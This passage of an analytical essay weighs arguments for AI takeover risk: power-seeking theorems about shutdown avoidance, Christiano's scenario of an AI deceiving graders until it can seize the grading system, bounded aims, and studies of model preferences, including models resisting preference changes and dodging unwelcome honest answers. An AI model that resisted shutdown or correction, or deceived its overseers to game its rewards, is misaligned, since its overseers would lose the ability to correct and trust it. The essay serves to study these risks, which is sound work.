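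More capable agents may be less consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the conditions of expected-utility theory. This may be because a mind that notices more differences between outcomes has more preferences that can conflict. The evidence comes from biology and may not carry over to AI, but researchers can measure whether language models become more consistent as they improve.

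Bales ends with the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push an AI somewhat closer to the ideal, especially in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a serious danger. This is plausible, but it gives little support to premise 1. A long campaign to take power from humanity would be new to the AI, so training and competition would have had little chance to remove its inconsistencies there.

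The argument also runs into the earlier problem that any behaviour can count as maximizing something. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent looks like the victim of a money pump, but if it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, it got exactly what it wanted. The argument about exploitation therefore needs a separate account of what AIs are likely to want, which consistency alone can't provide.

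### Switching off and staying on

Several theorems address Premise 3 directly, so it does not have to rely on money pumps. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a set of states connected by possible moves, with a reward attached to each state. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. The paper proves that under most assignments of rewards, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown if it has enough other places to end up.

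Suppose a robot can let its owner switch it off, or it can stay on and spend the rest of its time in the kitchen, the garden or the workshop. Its utility for each of these four outcomes is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, so a robot that always picks the best one stays on with probability 3/4.

The theorem counts the ways of rearranging a set of utilities, so it doesn't require random draws. If the four outcomes have utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, there are 24 arrangements. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If each utility in the example is instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0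 and 1, the average result is 1/2 for a robot that is off and 3/4 for one that can choose the best of three rooms.

Now make the robot imperfect. If its first move is random 20% of the time, it stays on with a probability of

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70

A robot that accepts anything good enough, and chooses evenly among the outcomes that qualify, still stays on with a probability of 3/4, because nothing in its method favours one outcome over another. This assumes that it chooses evenly among all four outcomes when none qualifies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general version of this result. It covers agents that choose better options more often than worse ones but not always, agents that examine a few options at random and take the best, and even agents that always choose the worst. A robot that always chooses the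 worst outcome also stays on with a probability of 3/4, because the lowest utility is just as likely as the highest to belong to a room.

So the result doesn't depend on perfect maximization. A robot that picked one of the four outcomes at random, with equal odds, would also stay on three times out of four, and nobody would say it was seeking power. The theorems come from counting outcomes, so they hold under many imperfections but show less about motives than their titles suggest.

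Some imperfections do change the result. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies only to "retargetable" agents, whose choices someone can redirect from shutdown to the other outcomes by rearranging their utilities. An agent that always shuts down isn't retargetable, and neither is a robot that accepts shutdown whenever shutdown is good enough. If 90% of outcomes are good enough for this robot, it stays on with a probability of only about 10%. It has the same random utilities and the same standard as the earlier robot. The only change is in how it chooses when several outcomes are good enough.

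Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better AI will be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores better can reach both the key in the first room and a sword several rooms away. It may stay in the first room if the key is worth more, but swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword.

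Defenders of the optimizer model need this kind of link between capability and behaviour, since it predicts that the tendency will grow as training improves. But a developer who can redirect an AI towards more outcomes can also redirect it towards more of the outcomes people want. How often that happens depends on which goals training produces.

### Trained goals are not random draws

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. Thorstad (2026) makes this a central objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one of his examples, an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value of 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the rearrangements matter only if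 its training could easily have produced them.

He compares this with a person deciding whether to help an old lady, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He assigns these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways of assigning those numbers to the four outcomes, a crime has the highest value, which is the same proportion as for the robot. Nobody concludes that a passer-by has a 75% chance of committing a crime. Most people acquire their values in ways that make such an assignment very unlikely, and adding more crimes to the list would hardly change that.

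The comparison shows that counting arrangements is a poor way to predict what an agent with a known history will do, but not that AI training is as reliable as a human upbringing. Turner and Tadepalli note that a reward changes a network's habits during training without necessarily becoming its goal. A designer who chooses a good reward may still get a network with a bad goal, and the theorems can't establish how often this happens.

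Thorstad also shows how easily the count changes. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the robot can move between but never leave. If the robot's owner offers ten such states instead of shutdown, and the robot's utilities are still random, the probability that it chooses one of the three rooms is only 3/13, or about 23%. If this works, the danger has an easy solution. If it fails because a sophisticated robot sees that all sheep-counting is much the same, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what the robot will do.

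A defender can reply that many goals depend on how the outcomes of staying on differ, while few depend on the number of sheep. A world with a million factories really is different from a world with none. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument rest on a claim about which differences matter to trained goals, instead of on a count of outcomes.

The example can include training that favours shutdown. Let the utilities again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and add a fixed amount *b* to the utility of shutdown. With *n* other outcomes, the probability that a perfect maximizer stays on is

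(1 − *b*) − (1 − *b*^(*n*+1)) / (*n* + 1)

| Utility added to shutdown | Stays on, with 3 other outcomes | Stays on, with 1,000 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A moderate preference for shutdown is enough to reverse the result when there are few alternatives. When there are a thousand, the robot probably values at least one of them very highly, so the preference for shutdown has to be stronger. The right-hand column treats all 1,000 outcomes as independent draws, so if many are variations on the same thing, as in Dreamland, the true figure will be closer to the one on the left.

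The last row also shows why the designers' task is difficult. A robot that always prefers shutdown will switch itself off immediately and never do any work. Its owner wants it to work until someone tells it to stop. Its preferences must therefore depend on the instruction, and it must not try to prevent the instruction from arriving.

### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad separates three claims that supporters of instrumental convergence often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

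The table can represent this too if *b* is subtracted from every outcome of staying on instead of added to shutdown. *b* then measures how much the robot dislikes what it must do to stay on. If it must lock up its owner, and *b* is 0.5, it stays on 27% of the time when staying on has three possible outcomes and 50% of the time when it has a thousand. An agent can thus value power and still refuse to do something it strongly dislikes to get it. A pessimist has to argue that the AI's dislike of harming people will be weak compared with what it could gain.

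Thorstad thinks current models already count against this. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it wouldn't and gave sensible moral reasons. But the answer shows only that the model recognizes what people consider wrong, and it could recognize that and still do it.

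Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), also draws on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow finds that if nothing is known about how designers shape an agent's desires, only a few goals are convergent: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Power over humanity is not among them. Gallow adds that disempowering people could close off options, because it might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the convergence thesis needs substantial extra assumptions to support a prediction that AI will resist shutdown.

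In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts that coherence arguments justify this assumption. He concludes that power is a convergent goal but may not predict much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, one option might bring money and the other friends in government.

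An agent that knows its own goal may also have no use for the more powerful option. Suppose a traveller reaches a fork where one road leads to a junction with access to three towns, and the other leads more directly to two of them. The junction offers more choice, but the traveller should go there only if the third town is their favourite. If each town is equally likely to be the favourite, the chance of that is one in three. Turner and colleagues use a case with this structure to show that seeking power can be a detour.

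Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. To see why, suppose the robot could reach every possible outcome by staying on, including switching itself off later. If it loses nothing by waiting and cares only about the final outcome, it can never do better by switching off now, whatever its utilities are. This conclusion doesn't depend on the robot's goals being random, so Thorstad's main objection doesn't apply. But the conclusion doesn't hold for a robot that cares about obeying the order to stop, because that robot cares about more than the final outcome.

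Premise 3 is therefore most secure for an AI that could take control of almost everything and judges actions only by their final results. The theorems assume premises 1 and 4, which concern whether such an AI will exist.

### Arguments that do without a maximizer

Some arguments for AI risk don't assume an ideal agent. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is about agents that plan strategically and have objectives that cause problems for people. Such an agent needs to understand that power would help it and to carry out a plan for getting some. It can do this even if its preferences about other things are inconsistent.

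Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, relies even less on rational-choice theory. He has long warned that the way developers train models could lead to an AI takeover. Training rewards models for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and models may learn to game the grading.

Suppose an AI can earn 80 points by doing a task honestly, or 95 by producing work that merely looks better to the graders. It could also try to take control of the grading system, earning 100 points if it succeeds and none if it fails. An AI that maximizes its expected score will deceive the graders until its chance of taking control rises above 95%, and then try to take control. Until then, its owners would have seen nothing worse than exaggerated reports. The argument only requires the AI to compare these three options in one situation, so showing that it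 has inconsistent preferences elsewhere would not refute the argument.

The example assumes that the AI has come to want a high score. Training might instead leave it with habits that earned high scores in the past, such as flattery and hiding mistakes. An AI with these habits could do a lot of harm in a bank or a hospital without planning to seize control. Christiano's argument gets from gaming the grading to a takeover only if the AI extends its behaviour to situations unlike its training and succeeds against people trying to stop it.

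Several of the charges against the optimizer model don't apply to this argument. It doesn't describe a perfect agent, so it isn't undermined by the fact that real machines fall short of one. It starts from how engineers train AI, so it can't be faulted for leaving that out. The complaint about missing institutions still applies, because developers can improve their tests, use separately trained monitors, or withdraw a model that cheats. The complaint about worst-case reasoning also applies if someone treats the mere possibility that cheating leads to a takeover as a reason to expect one.

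Here the charge about judgment supports the argument for AI risk. Christiano's problem arises because a score replaces a person's judgment about whether the AI really helped. Charles Hitch made the same complaint about weapons contractors. This argument therefore has more in common with RAND's criticism of its own methods than with RAND's theory of rational choice.

### Bounded aims

An AI can also be a maximizer without being dangerous. A chess program may choose the best move it can find, and play far better than any person, while considering only legal moves. It never tries to bribe its opponent or take over another computer to think faster, although either might help it win. Its aim is bounded, covering only part of the world and only certain ways of acting.

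A utility function can score actions as well as results. A company could train one AI to make as much money as possible from trading, and a second to make whatever trade the first would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise to do nothing. If the second AI has a utility of 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it, it is an expected-utility maximizer. It has no reason to seize more money or computing power, because neither would raise its score.

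The effect of a bound depends on what it limits. Bostrom's machine, built to make just 32 paperclips, has a limited aim but no limit on the means it uses. The chess program is safer because its means are limited. Bales contrasts it with a utility function that counts every game of chess won, at any time and in any place. An agent with that function would always have a use for more resources, even though chess itself is harmless.

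Developers have commercial reasons to prefer bounded agents. A company doesn't want an agent that might gamble with its customers' data, even for a good purpose. Companies already restrict their human employees in this way, partly because someone with the right values can still miscalculate. For writing software, an agent that cares only about the quality of its code may be just as useful as one that cares about the future of the world.

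The usual reply is that agents with unbounded aims will be easier to train and will outcompete others. A trading firm knows by the evening how much money its AI made that day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. A rule against deceiving people is even harder to enforce if the graders can't tell when the AI is deceiving them. In the example of the two trading AIs, the company has to build the unrestricted one first, and a capable enough one might do its damage before anyone could train the imitator. AIs that design other AIs might also treat the restrictions as obstacles and remove them.

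These difficulties are serious and grow as AI becomes more capable. But they concern the cost of training, the quality of supervision and the strength of competition, none of which is determined by a theorem about rational agents. If training a second, restricted AI costs as much as training the first, the safer system costs twice as much. A company with no close rival might accept that, but a company in a race like the one Abraham and colleagues describe might deploy the unrestricted AI instead.

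## What would count as evidence for either side

Researchers have to find out by observation whether companies will build agents with bounded aims and what goals training will give the agents. Some critics say the pessimists have framed their view so that no observation could prove it wrong.

### The charge that nothing could refute the pessimists

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one, but that a theory about how training shapes AI should also predict something about existing AIs. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

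The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and would probably lose money if governments took Yudkowsky and Soares's advice. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stake too, since their institute depends on people taking the danger seriously.

Much of the dispute is about six cases of AI misbehaviour in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They include a chatbot that made antisemitic remarks, a model that cheated on programming tasks and another that flattered its users. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect such cases if training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also cheat, flatter and hate, so the cases fit human drives better. S.K., who wrote a line-by-line reply to the essay, points to behaviour that is rarer in people, such as an obsession with spirals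 that several models share. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring, because humans supported the Nazis.

Both sides explain the cases after the fact, which is much easier than predicting them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, shows that even a correct prediction may deserve little credit. In 1998, researchers described training a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start and kept collecting the reward. Anyone who later predicted that AIs would exploit badly designed rewards was repeating something specialists already knew.

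Pessimists sometimes reply, correctly, that an ending can be easier to predict than the path to it. A spectator can be confident that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict a single move. But a forecaster who can predict the ending should usually be able to predict something about the path. The spectator should expect the amateur to be losing by the middle of the game, and an astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth should be able to say where it will be next week.

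Another reply on the forum is that logical arguments count as evidence alongside experiments, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Logic can show that an AI with certain aims would have reason to resist shutdown, but not that training produces those aims, which is the claim Barnett and colleagues want tested.

### Where the disagreement lies

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with researchers, executives and writers. They used language models to break each guest's arguments about AI into premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. Koçak et al. then paired every optimistic argument about human extinction with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for premises that could not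 both be true.

The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a "root" if it doesn't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. In an average pair, about 40% of the roots were about what causes what and 26% were forecasts. Only 19% were about present or past facts, and 11% were about values. This is fairly encouraging, because researchers can test claims about causes, and we will eventually see whether the forecasts were right.

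Koçak and colleagues discuss in detail, among other pairs, the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky, whose disagreement has two roots, one of which is testability. Andreessen says that arguments for extinction contain no testable hypothesis. Yudkowsky describes a specific danger point, when an AI can deceive its operators or get past their security. Koçak and colleagues attribute the view that predictions of doom are invalid speculation to only two speakers. But their scheme has no separate category for disputes about what counts as evidence, so it can't show how common such disputes are.

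The study also bears on the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that Yudkowsky and Soares resemble theologians, building long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist. On this podcast, at least, pessimists and optimists argued in fairly similar ways. Across all the AI risks the guests discussed, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Within each topic, both sides used much the same mix of facts, forecasts, causes and values.

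### How much one finding can show

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one view over another. It is the probability of the finding if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. To update a belief, multiply the old odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(finding | view 1) / P(finding | view 2)

Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.8 if the pessimists are right and 0.6 if the optimists are right. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should now give the pessimists a probability of 57%, and someone who started at 10% should move to 13%. These changes are small because the finding fits the optimists' view almost as well as the pessimists'.

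If researchers look for the finding and don't get it, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.4, and the person who started at 50% should drop to 33%. A result can support a view only if the opposite result would have counted against it. Pessimists therefore can't count both good and bad behaviour in the same test as support. They can consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence, but only if they think bad behaviour would be unlikely if the optimists were right.

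A single case of misbehaviour is especially weak evidence when millions of people use a model. Suppose the model would do something alarming in 1 in 1,000 conversations if the pessimists are right, and in 1 in 100,000 if the optimists are right. Over a million conversations, at least one alarming case is almost certain either way, so the likelihood ratio for finding one is close to 1. The total number of cases is much more useful, because the pessimists expect about 1,000 and the optimists about 10.

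Good behaviour can be just as uninformative. S.K. points out that no existing model could take over the world, so even a model that wanted to would have nothing to gain by trying. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague might be generous or might have poisoned the cookies, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

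The comparison is fair, but the cookies are only weak evidence that the colleague is harmless, since a poisoner would bring them too. People trust the colleague because they already know that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has that kind of experience with machines more capable than people. The two sides therefore start with different estimates of how likely such machines are to be dangerous, and friendly conversations with a machine do little to bring those estimates closer.

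Many weak findings can add up to strong evidence. Eight independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise a probability of 50% to about 91%. But eight reports of the same behavior in models from one company are not independent, and together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one report.

### Testing an idealization

A feather's slow fall doesn't refute the formula for objects falling in a vacuum. The formula's defenders can attribute the slowness to air resistance and predict that the feather will fall faster as the air gets thinner. If it fell more slowly instead, they would have a serious problem.

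One AI that accepts shutdown likewise doesn't refute the optimizer model, but it would count against the model if AI systems became less consistent in their goals with each more capable generation. Greater capability would then be moving AI away from the ideal optimizer. For this test to be fair, researchers have to measure capability separately from consistency, for example by the length of the tasks a system can finish. If they treated inconsistency as proof that a system wasn't capable, no result could count against the optimizer model.

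Evidence would also count against the optimizer model if an AI system came close to the ideal but didn't behave as the ideal would. Suppose that over four generations, the share of a system's choices that fit a single ranking of outcomes rises from 60% to 75%, 90% and 98%, while the share of tests in which it resists shutdown stays at 1%. The system would be getting closer to a maximizer without becoming more likely to resist shutdown. A defender who expected resistance to begin at 99.9% would have to say so before seeing the next result. Researchers would also need to check that the system wasn't behaving well only because it recognized the tests.

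### What each side should expect

The table below lists six things researchers could look for. Its last column describes the critics who think an AI's aims will stay fairly human and depend on its situation.

| What to observe | If the optimizer model is a good guide | If these critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency as capability grows** | Choices become more consistent, even in unfamiliar situations | Consistency levels off, or improves only on tasks that developers train |
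| **Aims in different contexts** | The same aims appear under different instructions and roles | Aims change with the instructions and the role |
| **Power-seeking without prompting** | Models seek access and resources that nobody suggested, and do so more as they improve | Models rarely do this unless a prompt or their training encourages it |
| **Direction of errors** | Harmful actions tend to serve the same end | Harmful actions have many unrelated results |
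| **Competition between developers** | Agents with fewer restrictions win customers | Customers prefer agents with narrow tasks and firm limits |
| **Trained norms in new situations** | Norms fail where breaking them pays and nobody is checking | Norms mostly hold, and lapses resemble human ones |

The words "without prompting" matter because a model that seeks power may simply be following instructions. If researchers tell a model to achieve its goal by any means, both sides should expect some ruthless behaviour. The result is more informative if nobody mentioned power and the model had an easy, honest way to finish its task.

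The direction of errors matters because errors in random directions partly cancel out. Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes 100 payment errors of $1,000 each. If each is equally likely to be too high or too low, the total will typically be within about $10,000 of the correct figure. If every error sends extra money to the same account, the total will be $100,000 too high, a difference that an auditor who only counted errors would miss.

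Competition matters because it affects which of the many possible AIs companies build. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the same objection to counting possible designs that Thorstad later made to counting possible goals. An aeroplane with ten windows that can each be open or closed has 1,024 possible arrangements, and all but one leave a window open. Nobody expects to fly in a plane with an open window, because manufacturers don't choose designs at random. What AI companies reward and what their customers buy are better evidence of which AIs will be built than a count of possible designs.

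Barnett and colleagues predict that AIs will absorb the norms they are taught, just as someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. They argue that AI training resembles a person's upbringing more than evolution, because natural selection could shape human motives only through genes, whereas training adjusts every part of the network that produces the behaviour.

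A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that being able to adjust every part of an AI system doesn't mean knowing which adjustments to make. Developers usually choose a fairly simple measure of success and see what results. S.K. adds that people often break the sexual norms of the culture that raised them. Testing whether an AI system follows a norm in situations its training didn't cover, and where breaking the norm would bring an advantage, could help settle this dispute.

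### What would refute the critics

Critics who say that the AI risk argument inherits the blind spots of Cold War rationality need to show that a flaw misled the Cold War strategists, that the AI argument shares the feature that caused the flaw, and that the argument's conclusion depends on that feature. Evidence against any of these would defeat the charge.

To show that formal analysis misled the strategists, historians would need to compare the analysts' advice with that of experienced officers on the same questions. A list of the analysts' failures isn't enough, since experienced people fail too. Historians could choose 40 decisions on which both groups gave advice, without first looking at how the advice turned out. If the two groups were equally good, the analysts would have only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing better in 30 or more of the 40. A result like that would make it hard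 to maintain that abstraction was the strategists' great weakness. RAND's study of bomber bases favours the analysts, but a single famous case is weak evidence because either side can pick one that suits it.

This comparison would be difficult because much of the strategists' advice was about a nuclear war that never happened, so nobody knows which advice would have worked best. Historians can check smaller claims, such as what a weapon would cost or how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, but they then have to judge how far success on those questions carries over to the larger one. Pessimists face the same problem when they draw conclusions about superintelligence from current models, and this should make the critics more patient with them.

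If the mathematics caused the error, people who used it should have made the error more often than people who didn't. The missile gap doesn't fit this pattern well, because intelligence officers and politicians exaggerated the threat without calculating expected utilities. A critic could still find the pattern elsewhere, for instance by comparing advisers who were trained in game theory with colleagues who had the same information but not the training.

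The charge would also fail if the AI argument reached its conclusion without assuming a maximizer, as Christiano's argument about AI systems gaming their grading tries to do. If a critic said that his argument still inherits the old blind spot just because it also ends in catastrophe, no evidence could refute that charge either, since it would apply to every warning of disaster.

The findings in the table also matter here. If capable models turned out to have stable aims and to seek power without prompting, the factors the optimizer model leaves out would not have changed those two predictions. Critics could then no longer call leaving them out a blind spot on those points.

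### Evidence that may come too late

The Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three questions that they don't settle and perhaps can't: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers want, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Researchers can work on the first question now and will learn about the third as it happens, but they may get a conclusive answer to the second only if an AI tries to overthrow humanity.

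Yudkowsky and Soares say that this leaves people with one try. Engineers can test and correct an AI before it is strong enough to kill everyone, but their methods must work by the time it is, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range of capability between a helpless AI and an unbeatable one. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't conquer the world. They expect developers to find and fix problems while AIs pass through this middle range, as they did when they made successive chatbots better at following instructions.

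Garfinkel gives a similar reason for hope in the interview with Lempel and colleagues. If AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy, people should see small failures before very large ones. He doesn't think this guarantees a good response, and notes that governments have handled climate change badly despite seeing it coming.

Small failures give useful warning only if people can recognize them. S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company improves its AI in steps, as Barnett and colleagues recommend. One version becomes misaligned, but nobody notices, because the researchers can no longer read its reasoning. By the time they find out, the next version is working against them. A story can't show how likely this is, but it does give a reason to watch whether people can still read and trust an AI's reasoning as it becomes more capable.

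How reassuring it is to see no warning depends on how likely a warning would be. Suppose that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and that safe AI never causes a false alarm. If 70% of catastrophes would give a clear warning by a certain date, and none has appeared by then, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If only 10% of catastrophes would give a warning by that date, the absence of a warning lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 18%. Optimists therefore need a reason to think warnings would come in time if they are to find their absence reassuring. Pessimists who are not reassured must think that clear warnings are unlikely before it is too late, and they should say so before the date arrives.

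Governments may have to act before anyone settles this. S.K. argues that even if superintelligence had an 80% chance of creating a utopia and only a 20% chance of committing genocide, nobody should build it until the chance of genocide was negligible. Anyone who accepts that argument needs to know whether the risk is really as high as 20%, and most of the findings in the table could raise or lower that estimate while there is still time to use it.

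## What experiments and incidents show so far

Researchers have begun to test some of these predictions on language models, starting with the prediction that an AI's choices become more consistent as it becomes more capable. The security tests in which several models entered real companies' systems in 2026 show what capable models did over many hours when a task went wrong, though nobody designed the tests to settle this dispute.

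### Choosing between two outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's preferences fit a single utility function. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which outcome it preferred. The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options to check whether order affected the answer.

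Models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average, following a bell curve. The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages are 2 and 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

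They fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. As models grew larger, the predictions became more accurate, and cycles, the circular preferences that a money pump exploits, became rarer. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

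All of this supports the optimizer model's prediction about consistency. The evidence is mixed on premise 3, that most aims give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Larger models were more opposed to future changes to their preferences, and preserving one's preferences is one of the aims on Bostrom's list. But models moderately favored outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this did not increase with capability. As capability grew, they more strongly disliked outcomes that would give an AI power by force. Mazeika and colleagues add that opposing change on a questionnaire doesn't show that a model would resist being changed.

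Critics object that forcing models to choose creates some of the consistency that experiments appear to find. A model with no preference between a kayak and a parrot still has to pick one, and its answer looks like a real preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say instead that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances. When asked to state their preferences, individual models gave one of these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time.

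Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. They concluded that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference, and counted such answers as a 50–50 split. Utility functions fitted this way predicted the models' other choices better, so the habit is not just noise.

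That still doesn't show that GPT-4o values a car and $3,000 equally, because it may be unable to compare them. The small-improvement test for incommensurable values is to offer slightly more, such as $3,100, and see whether the model then chooses the money. The three sums are too far apart for this test. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a more suitable design, which holds one option fixed and gradually varies the other.

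It is also unclear whose preferences these are. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A single model can therefore produce very different utility functions in different roles, as critics who think utility depends on context would expect. A model's ordinary answers may be much more stable. GPT-4o's rankings hardly changed when the questions were in another language or followed a long extract of software code.

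### From choosing to acting

A preference matters for safety only if it affects what a model does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, the models could do a shorter or a longer version of the same job. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

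More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, so the earlier finding holds for newer models and for choices with consequences. But the models still had to choose one of two options, and several strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position on the page, which Wang and colleagues corrected for statistically.

Wang and colleagues also point out that training doesn't obviously explain many of these preferences. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it. This gives some support to premise 2, that an AI's aims will differ from the ones people intended, but less to premise 3, because an AI can choose metaphors over alphabetical lists without having any future goal that power would help it achieve.

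In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven models, with questions about outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

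A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, the entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. The models were capable of better work. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that encouragement.

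The rankings may be only answers to a questionnaire that don't motivate anything. Or the models may not have believed the sponsor's promise, in which case a perfect maximizer would have ignored it too. One result counts somewhat against the second explanation. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the entries got worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful causes, so this could be a trained reaction to the words. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time, and other preferences might have had more effect.

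### Systematic and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. They wanted to know how much of a model's error is consistent, as the pursuit of a wrong goal would make it, and how much is scattered, so they divided the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

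As an illustration, imagine four machines that should each put 100 millilitres into every bottle:

| | Amounts in four bottles | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady machine** | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| **Erratic machine** | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| **Old model** | 100, 120, 100, 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| **New model** | 98, 106, 98, 106 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

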